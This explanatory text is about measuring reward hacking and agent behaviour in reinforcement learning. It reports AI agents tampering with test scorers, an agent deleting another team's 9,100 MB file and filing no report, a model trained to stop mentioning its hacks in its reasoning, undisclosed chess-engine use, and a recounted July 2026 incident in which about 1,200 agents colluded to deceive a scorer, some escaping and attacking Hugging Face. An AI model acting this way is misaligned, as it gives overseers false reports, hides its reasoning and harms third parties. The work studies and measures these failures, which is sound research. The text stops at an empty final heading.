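To train a model on programming, a developer collects tasks that a program can mark. Each comes with tests that a correct solution will pass, just as a mathematics problem comes with a known answer. The model attempts the task, the grader gives 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed. One attempt is an episode, and its return is the grader's 0 or 1, so the expected return is the probability of passing:

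$$J(\pi) = 1 \times P(\text{pass}) + 0 \times P(\text{fail}) = P(\text{pass}).$$

A pass rate is therefore an average return, but it carries less information. When every return is 0 or 1, a pass rate of 70% on a task means that 70% of the returns are 1 and the rest are 0. The spread, the returns of the worst rollouts and every other statistic of the returns can be calculated from the average, so they add no information about the agent.

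Many developers train with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s} .$$

If two of eight attempts pass, with passes scored 1 and failures 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.73 for each pass and −0.58 for each failure. Training then makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If one of the two attempts passed by cheating, it also gets 1.73, so its steps become more likely too.

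*EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark of programming tasks that deliberately makes cheating easy. For example, an agent can write a program that merely returns the expected answers to the known tests, or edit the test files. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) has longer tasks in which agents can skip a verification step or work out the answer from information stored near the task. The US standards agency NIST points out that developers must design training tasks carefully to stop models settling on such solutions. The same loopholes also inflate published scores, because benchmarks use the same kind of grader as training tasks.

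### Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in each scenario, then averages the 25 shares.

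| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Models from one company differ nearly as much as models from different companies, so a developer's name is a poor guide to a particular model's results.

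Gray Swan counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A grader that measured only free space would have passed the run, and a definition of cheating limited to fooling the scorer would exclude it.

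### The uncertainty of one rate

If each scenario had one variant, 25 scenarios repeated five times would give 125 runs per model, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be a single run. Every rate would then be a multiple of 0.8%, but Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% is not, so some scenarios probably have several variants, which would make the total higher than 125.

If the 125 runs were independent, a rate of 4.1% would have a standard error of

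$$\sqrt{\frac{0.041 \times 0.959}{125}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 points, and a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 7.6%. The interval that Faisal reports for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is almost as wide. Either the total is not much above 125, or repeated runs of one scenario tend to turn out alike and add little. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4% however often the testers repeat them. A different set of 25 scenarios might have included three like that one, or none.

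For GPT-6.2 Astra, one cheat in 125 independent runs gives an exact 95% interval of 0.02% to 4.4% for its cheating rate. That rate is 3.3 points lower than Opus 5.5's, with a standard error of 1.9, so the order of the two could be luck. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be luck. Even if each scenario's five runs always turned out the same, leaving Gemini 3.8 Flash with only 25 independent results, the interval around its 62.8% rate would run from about 44% to 82%.

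Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% "of scenarios", which cannot be right, since one scenario out of 25 is already 4%. If a model cheats in one run out of five in a quarter of all scenarios, it cheats in 5% of runs, but a buyer who read that as 5% of scenarios would wrongly conclude that 95% of tasks are safe.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether each "cheat" was really cheating.

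### Finding one command among hundreds

To calculate a cheating rate, a person or a program first has to identify which runs contained cheating. *EvilGenie* compared human review with three automatic methods: extra tests that the agent never saw, a check for edited test files, and a second language model that judges the agent's work. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added very little.

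Cheating is harder to find in longer tasks. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used language models to search them, as described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. HackBench tests such reviewers on 169 transcripts of agents doing AI research, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*. Of these, 41 contain naturally occurring cheating, and Meta's researchers inserted cheats into the other 128. A transcript has 264 commands on average, and typically only one of them is the cheat.

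The reviewers had to name the exact command. Meta scored them by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged commands that were really cheats) with recall $R$ (the share of cheats that the reviewer flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} .$$

The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100. A reviewer that finds 65% of the cheats and is right in 65% of its accusations would score about the same. Counting cheating runs is easier than locating the cheating command, because a reviewer can pick the wrong command and still be right that the run contained a cheat. But the result is still a reason to ask for the reviewer's error rates whenever a cheating rate depends on a reviewer.

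These errors do the most damage to low rates. If a share $q$ of the runs contain cheating, and the reviewer catches a share $c$ of those and wrongly accuses a share $f$ of the honest ones, the measured rate is

$$cq + f(1-q) .$$

With $c$ = 90% and $f$ = 2%, a true cheating rate of 60% gives a measured rate of 54.8%, which is close enough for most purposes. But if the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the flagged runs are honest.

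*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in an existing set of command-line tasks so that a program can detect for certain whether an agent used one. An agent that exploits a loophole other than the planted ones may still go unnoticed.

### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

Models write out their reasoning before they act, and they often mention a shortcut that they are about to take. Searching this text for such remarks is a cheap way to measure cheating, but Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how it can fail. In one training run, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. The run was small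 and not part of any production model. Between its beginning and its end:

- terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions;
- the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who tracked only the first figure would have reported a large improvement. Suppose the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in the number of shortcuts, from 1,000 to 1,260. Shortcuts that the model didn't mention then rose about fourfold, from 112 to 459, while those it mentioned fell only from 888 to 801. Hacking terms fell much more sharply, which would mean that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

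In a similar run at Google, after the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports the explanation that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning them. Two small runs are too few to estimate the usual size of the effect, because seeds alone can change a language model considerably. But as with other proxy rewards, training improved the quantity it acted on, which here was the model's text rather than its conduct.

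A behaviour measure can improve while the behaviour stays the same or gets worse. A paper that reports such a measure should state whether anything in training rewarded or penalised it, even by accident. The paper should also include at least one measure of what the agent did, such as which files it changed, because a model cannot improve that measure just by changing how it words things.

Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is no better. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tasks that required breaking into a simulated system and finding a hidden string. The rules were clear and each task had an intended solution. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five used workarounds or actions that the rules explicitly prohibited. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model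 the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of them did not admit it when asked.

### Real work beyond the permitted limit

Many disputes about cheating concern whether the agent had a fair alternative and whether the shortcut actually earned reward. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) settles both questions before training by building only tasks that meet two conditions. Let $V(\tau)$ be the reward for an attempt $\tau$, measured from a baseline that counts as adequate work, and let $C$ be the set of attempts that obey the stated rules.

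1. The agent can do the job within the rules: some attempt in $C$ completes the task with $V(\tau) \ge 0$.
2. Breaking the rules pays more than any permitted approach:

$$\max_{\tau \in C} V(\tau) < \max_{\tau \notin C} V(\tau) .$$

Suppose an agent has ten jobs to process and permission to make 100 calls to a paid service. Finishing five jobs counts as adequate, and the agent can finish six with 100 calls. The software will accept 150 calls, which would let the agent finish all ten. The first condition holds because the agent can finish at least five jobs within its limit, and the second because it can finish more by exceeding the limit.

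Shen proves each condition by carrying out an example with the same tools the agent has. For the second condition, he also calculates an upper limit on what any attempt that follows the rules could earn. If an agent breaks a rule and earns more than this limit, the violation was certainly profitable, and nobody has to judge the agent's intentions.

He then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on the task reward alone, using two kinds of task. When the agent could call an outside service, training increased the amount of real work, but when the allowance was tight, the agent did that work much more often through unauthorised use. When the agent had to repair software and publish evidence that it worked, the reported score rose almost to its maximum while the actual repairs got worse. An independent check of the work would reveal only the second problem, because the first agent's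 work was genuine, so detecting both requires counting rule violations.

In one experiment, tempting tasks made up only a quarter of the training mixture, yet after 128 updates the agent committed a certified profitable violation in 97.9% of attempts on the service task. This is probably because the other tasks can reward the same actions when the agent has permission to take them, so training strengthens the habit across all tasks unless the agent also learns to check for permission.

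The remedy was a penalty of $\lambda$ for any attempt that broke a rule at any point. Following the rules is then the best policy if $\lambda$ is larger than the gap between the highest reward available by breaking them and the highest available without doing so. If those rewards are 1.0 and 0.6, any penalty above 0.4 is enough in principle, and Shen used 1. On 32 new tasks in which the requirements for evidence changed along the way, the model trained with the penalty completed 89.1% without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task reward alone. Both models did all of the real work, so a table that reported only the work done would have shown no difference between them.

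The penalty worked less well on a model that had already learned to break the rules, reducing the violations but not eliminating them. It also requires a program that can recognise every violation. Shen could write one because he had designed the tasks, but most employers could not do so for their own rules.

### Needless searches with the same accuracy

Unwanted behaviour can also be merely pointless, and so leave the pass rate almost unchanged. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which a Python program helps. They added an irrelevant label, such as a tag that looks like an entry in a web index, to all the factual questions, so the label and the need to search always occurred together in training. They then tested the agents on mathematics problems, each with and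 without the label.

On a set of school-level problems, the agent trained with the web-index tag searched the web on 40.1% of the problems with the tag and 0.9% of the same problems without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it. The tag changed whether the agent searched on about four problems in ten, but a reader who saw only the accuracy figures would conclude that it made almost no difference.

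The arithmetic of a 0-or-1 reward explains why. If the agent picks tool $T$ with probability $\pi(T \mid x)$ on question $x$, its pass probability is

$$P(\text{pass} \mid x) = \sum_T \pi(T \mid x)\, P(\text{pass} \mid x, T) .$$

If the agent ignores the search results and solves the problem anyway, $P(\text{pass} \mid x, T)$ is the same whether or not it searches. The sum then doesn't depend on how often it searches, so training does not discourage searching.

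Another label, which told the agent to put its final answer between two markers, raised the search rate on the same problems by only 9.5 points, but accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 81.6%. Each label had its own training run, so differences between seeds may explain part of the contrast between labels. Even so, the size of a change in behaviour poorly predicted the size of the change in score.

The researchers argue that agents form such habits only with tools they have learned to use well. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but stayed at 45 to 50% on the mathematics problems, and labels suggesting Python caused hardly any needless use of Python. A comparison of one mastered tool with one unmastered tool is weak evidence for a general rule. When the researchers put the Python-like labels on the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5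 points, so the label's meaning evidently also matters.

A small language model classified each tool call as necessary or unnecessary, and the agent lost 0.5 points for each unnecessary one. This penalty reduced the search rate on the school problems to 0.2%, with or without the web-index tag. Accuracy on the tagged problems was 92.8%, about ten points higher than without the penalty.

### Whose ability is a chess engine?

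Shen's agents had explicit rules, but many tests of cheating rely on a rule the agent is supposed to infer, so the result can depend on how the instructions are worded. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment by Dean Valentine in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a very strong program. The instructions say that the test measures "your ability to play chess" and that only a win scores. The same computer has a chess engine, and nothing forbids using it.

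Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and did not disclose the engine use in its final report. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file that defined them as what one can work out through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, with no mention of engines or tools. Astra read the file at the start of each of five games, did not use the engine, and lost all five.

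Five games are too few to estimate a rate, since 0 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate as high as 52%, but they are enough to show that the wording mattered. If it had made no difference, the chance that all five games without the engine would fall in the second group is 1 in 53,130. Hoang then tried 41 wordings three times each and retested the five most promising in ten fresh games each, which avoids reporting a lucky first result. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" cut engine use to one of the ten games. With a linked file that said only "Your own knowledge", the engine was used in three of ten.

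The pass rate fell from 95% to zero. Both figures came from the same model, opponent and grader, but the 95% measured the engine's strength and the zero measured how well Astra itself played chess.

Hoang concludes that a test should distinguish a model that fails to infer an unstated rule from one that knowingly breaks a rule. A model trained to use tools could reasonably treat those tools as part of its ability. Brendan Long replied that this does little to reassure users. A tester can try 41 wordings and see which one works, but someone giving an agent real work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they meant.

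Both points are sound. Engine use in 20 out of 20 games is strong evidence that Astra will use a method that isn't forbidden to win, but only weak evidence that it will break a rule it has understood. Its failure to mention the engine is harder to excuse, though a player who thought the engine was allowed might also see no reason to mention it. Earlier models were just as sensitive to wording. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared older models, including OpenAI's o3, and concluded that such tests are noisy and easy to game.

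### The effect of other agents

A cheating rate can also depend on what the agent has seen other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The researcher told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

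Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents who had earlier seen one cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

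With so many agents, these rates have little sampling error. But nobody could have predicted the 94% from a narrow interval around 33%, because such an interval covers only more runs under the same conditions. Gray Swan's rates are likewise limited to its own 25 scenarios, and a company that lets agents share their work could see a very different rate.

Faisal recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to work on the benchmark in isolation. Some escaped from the test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

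### What to do with cheating runs in a headline score

After testers find cheating runs, they must still decide how to count them in the score. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found an extreme case in early 2026. It reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode task set, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

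Imagine 100 attempts of that kind in which 80 pass by cheating, 12 pass honestly and 8 fail honestly. There are three obvious ways to score them:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 92 / 100 | 92% |
| Leave them out | 12 / 20 | 60% |
| Count them as failures | 12 / 100 | 12% |

Counting cheats as passes credits the agent with work it did not do. Counting them as failures is fair if the score is meant to show how often a user gets what they asked for, but it may understate the agent's skill, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving them out overstates the agent's skill if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. If the attempts without cheating would have gone the same way, an agent with no chance to cheat would have passed between 12% and 92% of the time, because 80 of the 100 attempts passed by cheating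 and each of those could have passed or failed. When the cheating rate is 0.8%, the choice of how to count cheats hardly affects the score.

Counting cheats as passes or failures can also change a score that is not a percentage. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half of the time. Suppose a model honestly passes 50% of four-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks, and passes another 15% of the eight-hour tasks by cheating. Its time horizon is four hours if the cheats count as failures and eight hours if they count as passes. On a chart of progress over time, readers could mistake that difference for the improvement from a new generation of models.

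Readers can redo the calculation only if testers publish the number of runs that passed by cheating, or the runs themselves. NIST gives the example of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs that stores the logs of submitted agents. After people discovered that agents could look up information in a project's version history, others checked the logs to see how much the loophole had affected the published rankings.

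## How to describe behaviour next to a learning curve

Testers can report a cheating rate beside a pass rate once they have decided what counts as cheating. Researchers can do the same for any other behaviour they can define, and they can track it throughout training. The simplest method is to calculate one number for the behaviour at every checkpoint and plot it under the learning curve.

### Behaviour measures

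Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a behaviour measure as any function that turns a policy into a number:

$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R} .$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies, and a larger $m(\pi)$ means that policy $\pi$ shows the behaviour more strongly. The idea of behaviour comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who described it as a tendency to take certain actions in certain situations. One of the paper's examples is a warehouse robot that "plays chicken" by driving too fast towards people. This has the four properties that the researchers require of a behaviour:

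- Action-based: it consists of actions the agent tends to choose, such as speeding up.
- Recurring: it happens in many episodes.
- Graded: a policy can show it strongly, weakly or anywhere in between.
- Scoped: only some situations and some kinds of action matter, here movement towards people.

How often an action recurs matters because each instance can be harmless. The researchers imagine a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. Nothing is wrong with the song, but how often it plays needs explaining.

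Most of their measures average some feature of the policy's choices over a stored set of observations $\mathcal{D}$:

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[g(\pi(\cdot \mid o))\big] .$$

The function $g$ picks out the feature of interest. For a self-driving car, tailgating could be measured as the probability of not slowing down, averaged over observations in which another car is close ahead. For a robot, jerkiness could be measured as the squared change in its action from one observation to the next. For a recommendation system, popularity bias could be measured as the probability of recommending one of the most popular items.

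### A driving agent that began to crash more often

The researchers demonstrate the idea on a simulated four-lane highway with fifty other cars. At each step the agent can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. It earns up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping right, and loses 1 for a collision, which also ends the episode. In the right-hand lane, it earns 0.1 per step at 20 metres per second and 0.5 at 30.

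In the first million steps of training, the agent learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, the rate had reached 0.85. The agent then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, but its return still rose because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties.

To follow this change, the researchers chose six observations, each from two steps before a crash. In two of them the agent had steered left, in two it had steered right and in two it had sped up. Their measure is the average probability that a policy repeats the action $a_i$ that led to the crash:

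$$m_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \pi(a_i \mid o_i) .$$

A policy that repeated the six actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 would score 0.5. The researchers plot $m_c$ throughout training. They say they "cherry-picked" the six observations, and they offer the measure only as a proof of concept.

### What fixed observations leave out

Because the observations are fixed, calculating $m_c$ takes six passes through the network and no new episodes, and repeating the calculation gives the same answer. It is also possible to differentiate the measure with respect to the network's weights $\theta$. Rachum and colleagues propose using this to find the experiences that taught the agent a behaviour. Each training record $z_i$ would get an influence score,

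$$I_i = \big\langle \nabla_\theta\, m(\pi_\theta),\ \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}(\theta, z_i) \big\rangle ,$$

which compares the direction that increases the behaviour with the direction in which that record pushed the weights. They have not yet implemented this method.

However, such a measure does not account for what happens after the action. A policy might never get into any of the six situations and still have a high $m_c$, or it might handle all six well and crash in other ways. The tailgating measure has a similar weakness. An agent that always changes lanes to get away from the car ahead never chooses to slow down, so it gets the maximum score for tailgating.

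Rachum and colleagues describe further difficulties. One driver may start to overtake 20 metres behind the next car and another 10 metres behind it, so a measure based on an observation at 20 metres would miss the second driver's overtaking. A trained policy may also act senselessly in situations it never meets, and a stored observation could be one of these. Overtaking also takes several actions at different times, which a simple average cannot capture.

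Their definition is broader than their examples. It also covers the expected number of crashes per episode and the expected return, since in a given environment both are functions from policies to numbers. These measures do reflect consequences, but researchers have to estimate them from rollouts, which takes computing time and adds noise. It makes sense to calculate a fixed-observation measure at every checkpoint and count real events at fewer of them.

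### Counts of harmful events

Safe reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that trains agents under safety limits, already reports such counts. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as its standard form and introduced a set of test environments called Safety Gym. The environment gives a cost as well as a reward, and the task is to find

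$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le b ,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected total cost and $b$ is the limit. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, extended the environments and compared 16 algorithms. Their robots incur costs for entering hazardous areas, hitting pillars or moving fragile vases, among other things. In the velocity tasks, the robot earns more by running faster but has to respect a speed limit.

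*OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, plots reward and cost side by side, with a dashed line at the cost limit of 25. On the velocity task for the four-legged Ant, ordinary TRPO would look successful from its reward curve alone, with an average reward of 6,027, but its average cost was 933, about 37 times the limit.

Readers need a rule for combining the two numbers. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first checks which methods keep to the cost limit, then compares reward only among those, so a higher reward cannot make up for extra harm.

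The paper summarises both reward and cost by the interquartile mean. This is a poor way to measure safety because it can hide failed runs. If 16 of 20 runs have a cost of 10 and the other four have a cost of 500, the mean is 108, well above a limit of 25, but the interquartile mean is 10. An ordinary average can also hide rare episodes with very high costs. If 99% of episodes have a cost of 0 and 1% have a cost of 2,000, the average is 20, which is within the limit. A paper should therefore also report the share of episodes over the limit and the cost of the worst episodes.

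Harm during training is separate from the safety of the final policy, because an agent learning on a real robot can break things long before it performs well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) plots return against the cumulative number of safety violations, which shows how many violations each algorithm had before reaching a given return. Raising the penalty for unsafe states reduced violations but slowed learning. A cumulative count can never fall, so it does not show whether the final policy is safe.

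Such counts work only for events that someone listed in advance and that the simulator can detect. If nobody lists breaking a vase as an event, a robot can break every vase without penalty.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

Watching an agent can reveal things that nobody listed, as the boat race did. But nobody can watch every rollout, so someone has to choose. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, automated the choice with an algorithm of the same name. It relies on Q-values, the agent's own estimates of the future reward from each available action. The importance of a state $s$ is the gap between the best and the worst action there:

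$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a) .$$

Suppose Pac-Man is next to a ghost, and the agent estimates that it will score 900 more points if it turns away but 100 if it carries on. The importance of that moment is the difference, 800. In an empty corridor the two estimates might be 900 and 890, so the importance would be 10. In the experiments, the algorithm kept the five most important moments from 50 simulated games, each as a 40-step clip. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also avoids clips that are too similar.

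Amir and Amir tested the clips with three Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. They showed 40 people clips of two agents at a time, without the score, and asked which agent should play for them. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Clips from the start of play misled people most when they compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early.

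In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the original on the hardest comparison and about as well on the others. In both experiments, people's confidence often did not match their accuracy. The researchers suggest that viewers did not realise what the clips had left out.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that importance scores of this kind tend to pick out extreme behaviour. That is useful where mistakes have serious consequences, but it gives a poor picture of typical behaviour. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may act alike at the most important moments, so their clips look alike.

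A more serious problem for detecting unwanted behaviour is that Q-values estimate the proxy reward. If the designers forgot to penalise broken vases, breaking one makes no difference to the Q-values, so the algorithm is no more likely to select that moment.

### Frogger players and the effect of selection

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared 11 ways of choosing clips. They trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river, jumping between logs to reach the lily pads. One agent played well. Another could see cars from so far away that it was too cautious and often ran out of time. The third lost 10,000 points whenever it died in the river, twice the reward for reaching a lily pad, so it stayed out of the water and never finished a level.

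The selection methods used different signs of "interestingness", such as how often the agent met a situation, how certain it was about what to do, and whether the situation was better or worse than those that could follow. The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of the 11 kinds of summary, each for all three agents, and believed the players were human. They answered questions about where each player spent its time, where it needed practice and how good it was. The researchers compared the answers with data from 2,000 test games per agent.

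Clips of only good moments or only bad ones gave people wrong impressions. The researchers scored answers about where the cautious agent needed practice on a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the data) to 1. Answers scored 0.75 after clips of rare situations alone, 0.16 after clips of common ones alone, and 0.04 after an equal mixture. Summaries with one clip of each of six kinds were more varied, but they led to poor judgements and left viewers the least confident. No method worked best for every agent and every question.

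The agent with the faulty reward was the hardest to understand. Viewers thought it needed practice everywhere, while the researchers say its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs. But their scoring method could not have counted that answer as correct, because it measured the need for practice by the number of deaths in each region, and this agent never entered the river and so never died there. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest showing performance figures with the clips, which would have made it obvious that the agent never got past the first level.

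Researchers who publish videos should state how they chose them. One simple method, based on Tanaka and Mahmood's percentile curves, is to rank the training runs by score and show the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. For a single trained policy, researchers can rank its rollouts by return in the same way. They should also include a few rollouts picked at random before anyone watches them, because ranking by return cannot distinguish between different behaviours that earn the same return. Five random rollouts have only a 41% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 10% of episodes, and it takes 22 to raise that chance to 90%.

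### ForageWorld

A few clips are not enough to answer some questions, such as whether an agent changed its strategy halfway through training or chooses where to go from what it remembers. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied an agent roughly as biologists study a foraging animal, using statistical models of its movements and recordings of its internal activity.

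Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares with a new layout in every episode. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, avoid predators and sleep when it is tired. Cows run out for a while where the agent has eaten them, so it has to move on and come back later. The reward at each step is

$$R = 0.1 \times \big(1 + \text{sign}(\text{health} - 5) + \text{sign}(\text{food} - 5) + \text{sign}(\text{drink} - 5) + \text{sign}(\text{energy} - 5)\big) ,$$

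where each sign is 1 if the level is above 5 and −1 if it is below. The agent earns 0.5 when all four levels are high and −0.3 when all are low. The paper says the reward is positive only when all four are above the threshold, but by this formula two high and two low levels still earn 0.1. The reward also hides which need the agent neglects, since it earns 0.3 whether it is thirsty or tired.

The researchers trained the agent with PPO for 3 billion steps. Its network included a recurrent layer of 512 units, which works as a memory by carrying information from one step to the next. In the main experiments, the network also had to predict the agent's position relative to its starting point.

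They first looked at the agent's paths. In a new arena, the agent made gradually wider loops around its starting point, then began to return directly to places where it had found food. To divide the paths into phases, they used an algorithm to group short stretches of movement by step length and turning angle. This gave three types of movement: short-range, mid-range and long-range. They then used a second model to test which circumstances coincided with a change of type. Short-range movement was common near food, and mid-range movement often coincided with the presence of predators.

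The researchers next fitted a regression to predict which food patch the agent would revisit, based on its history with every known patch. They took its position 50 steps before each meal as the point of choice. The agent preferred patches it had visited more recently, patches where it had seen more cows, and patches where it had eaten less often. It avoided patches where it had met more predators, and nearby water made no difference. These are correlations, but they describe a sensible strategy of weighing food against danger.

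The researchers then tested whether the recurrent layer contained information about where the agent was going. They recorded its activity $h_t$, a list of 512 numbers, and fitted a linear formula to predict the agent's displacement $\Delta t$ steps later:

$$\hat{Y}_{t+\Delta t} = W h_t + c .$$

They fitted $W$ and $c$ on the first 75% of each episode, with a penalty on large weights, and tested the formula on the rest. It beat a simple baseline for positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the future or the past.

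Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as evidence of planning in an agent with no explicit model of its world, but that conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. An agent that keeps walking in one direction has a predictable future position even if it doesn't plan. The researchers had also trained the network directly to track its position, and when they removed that part of the training, the formula did no better than the baseline.

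The behavioural findings are more secure, and several of them did not appear in the reward curve:

- Early in training, the agent mostly stayed near its starting point. After about 20,000 updates, a little under halfway through, it abruptly began to travel farther, make tools more often and balance food against water. The reward curve showed this change only in part.
- Agents that could see only what was in front of them ended with a similar reward to the others, but explored farther early on and searched small areas more thoroughly.
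- Agents that could not harm predators survived about as long as those that could, so the main defence was avoiding predators, not fighting them.
- Agents without training in position tracking did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The researchers say that this was not evident from the reward curves, and they explain it by the agents' inability to predict their own position.

The study covers one family of algorithms in one environment, and the researchers judged the resemblance to the search paths of ants and bees by eye. Each training run took one to two days on a single graphics processor, and the analysis needed a record of every movement, so few researchers will do the same. Such an analysis is most worthwhile when a paper makes a claim about strategy or memory, because an average return cannot support that kind of claim.

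### Reward Reports

None of these methods records what the designers wanted. The policy paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed recording this in a document completed before a system goes into use. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a template with six sections: system details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions it affects, the implementation, the evaluation and plans for maintenance.

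The section on purpose separates performance metrics, which are part of the reward or guide the tuning, from oversight metrics, which someone monitors but keeps out of the reward. The designers must explain why they left each oversight metric out. They also list known cases of reward hacking in similar systems and describe how theirs avoids them. The maintenance section lists events that should trigger a review, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold, and includes a log of changes. Continued review matters because a system that learns from its users can change their behaviour, which then changes the data it learns from.

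One example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to update with users' feedback. The template raised questions about how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation.

The paper presents examples but no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that such documents prevent failures. Designers can also fill in a template carelessly, as with the NeurIPS checklist. But a reader who knows the purpose can at least see where the reward departs from it.

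### A sample report for the parcel robots

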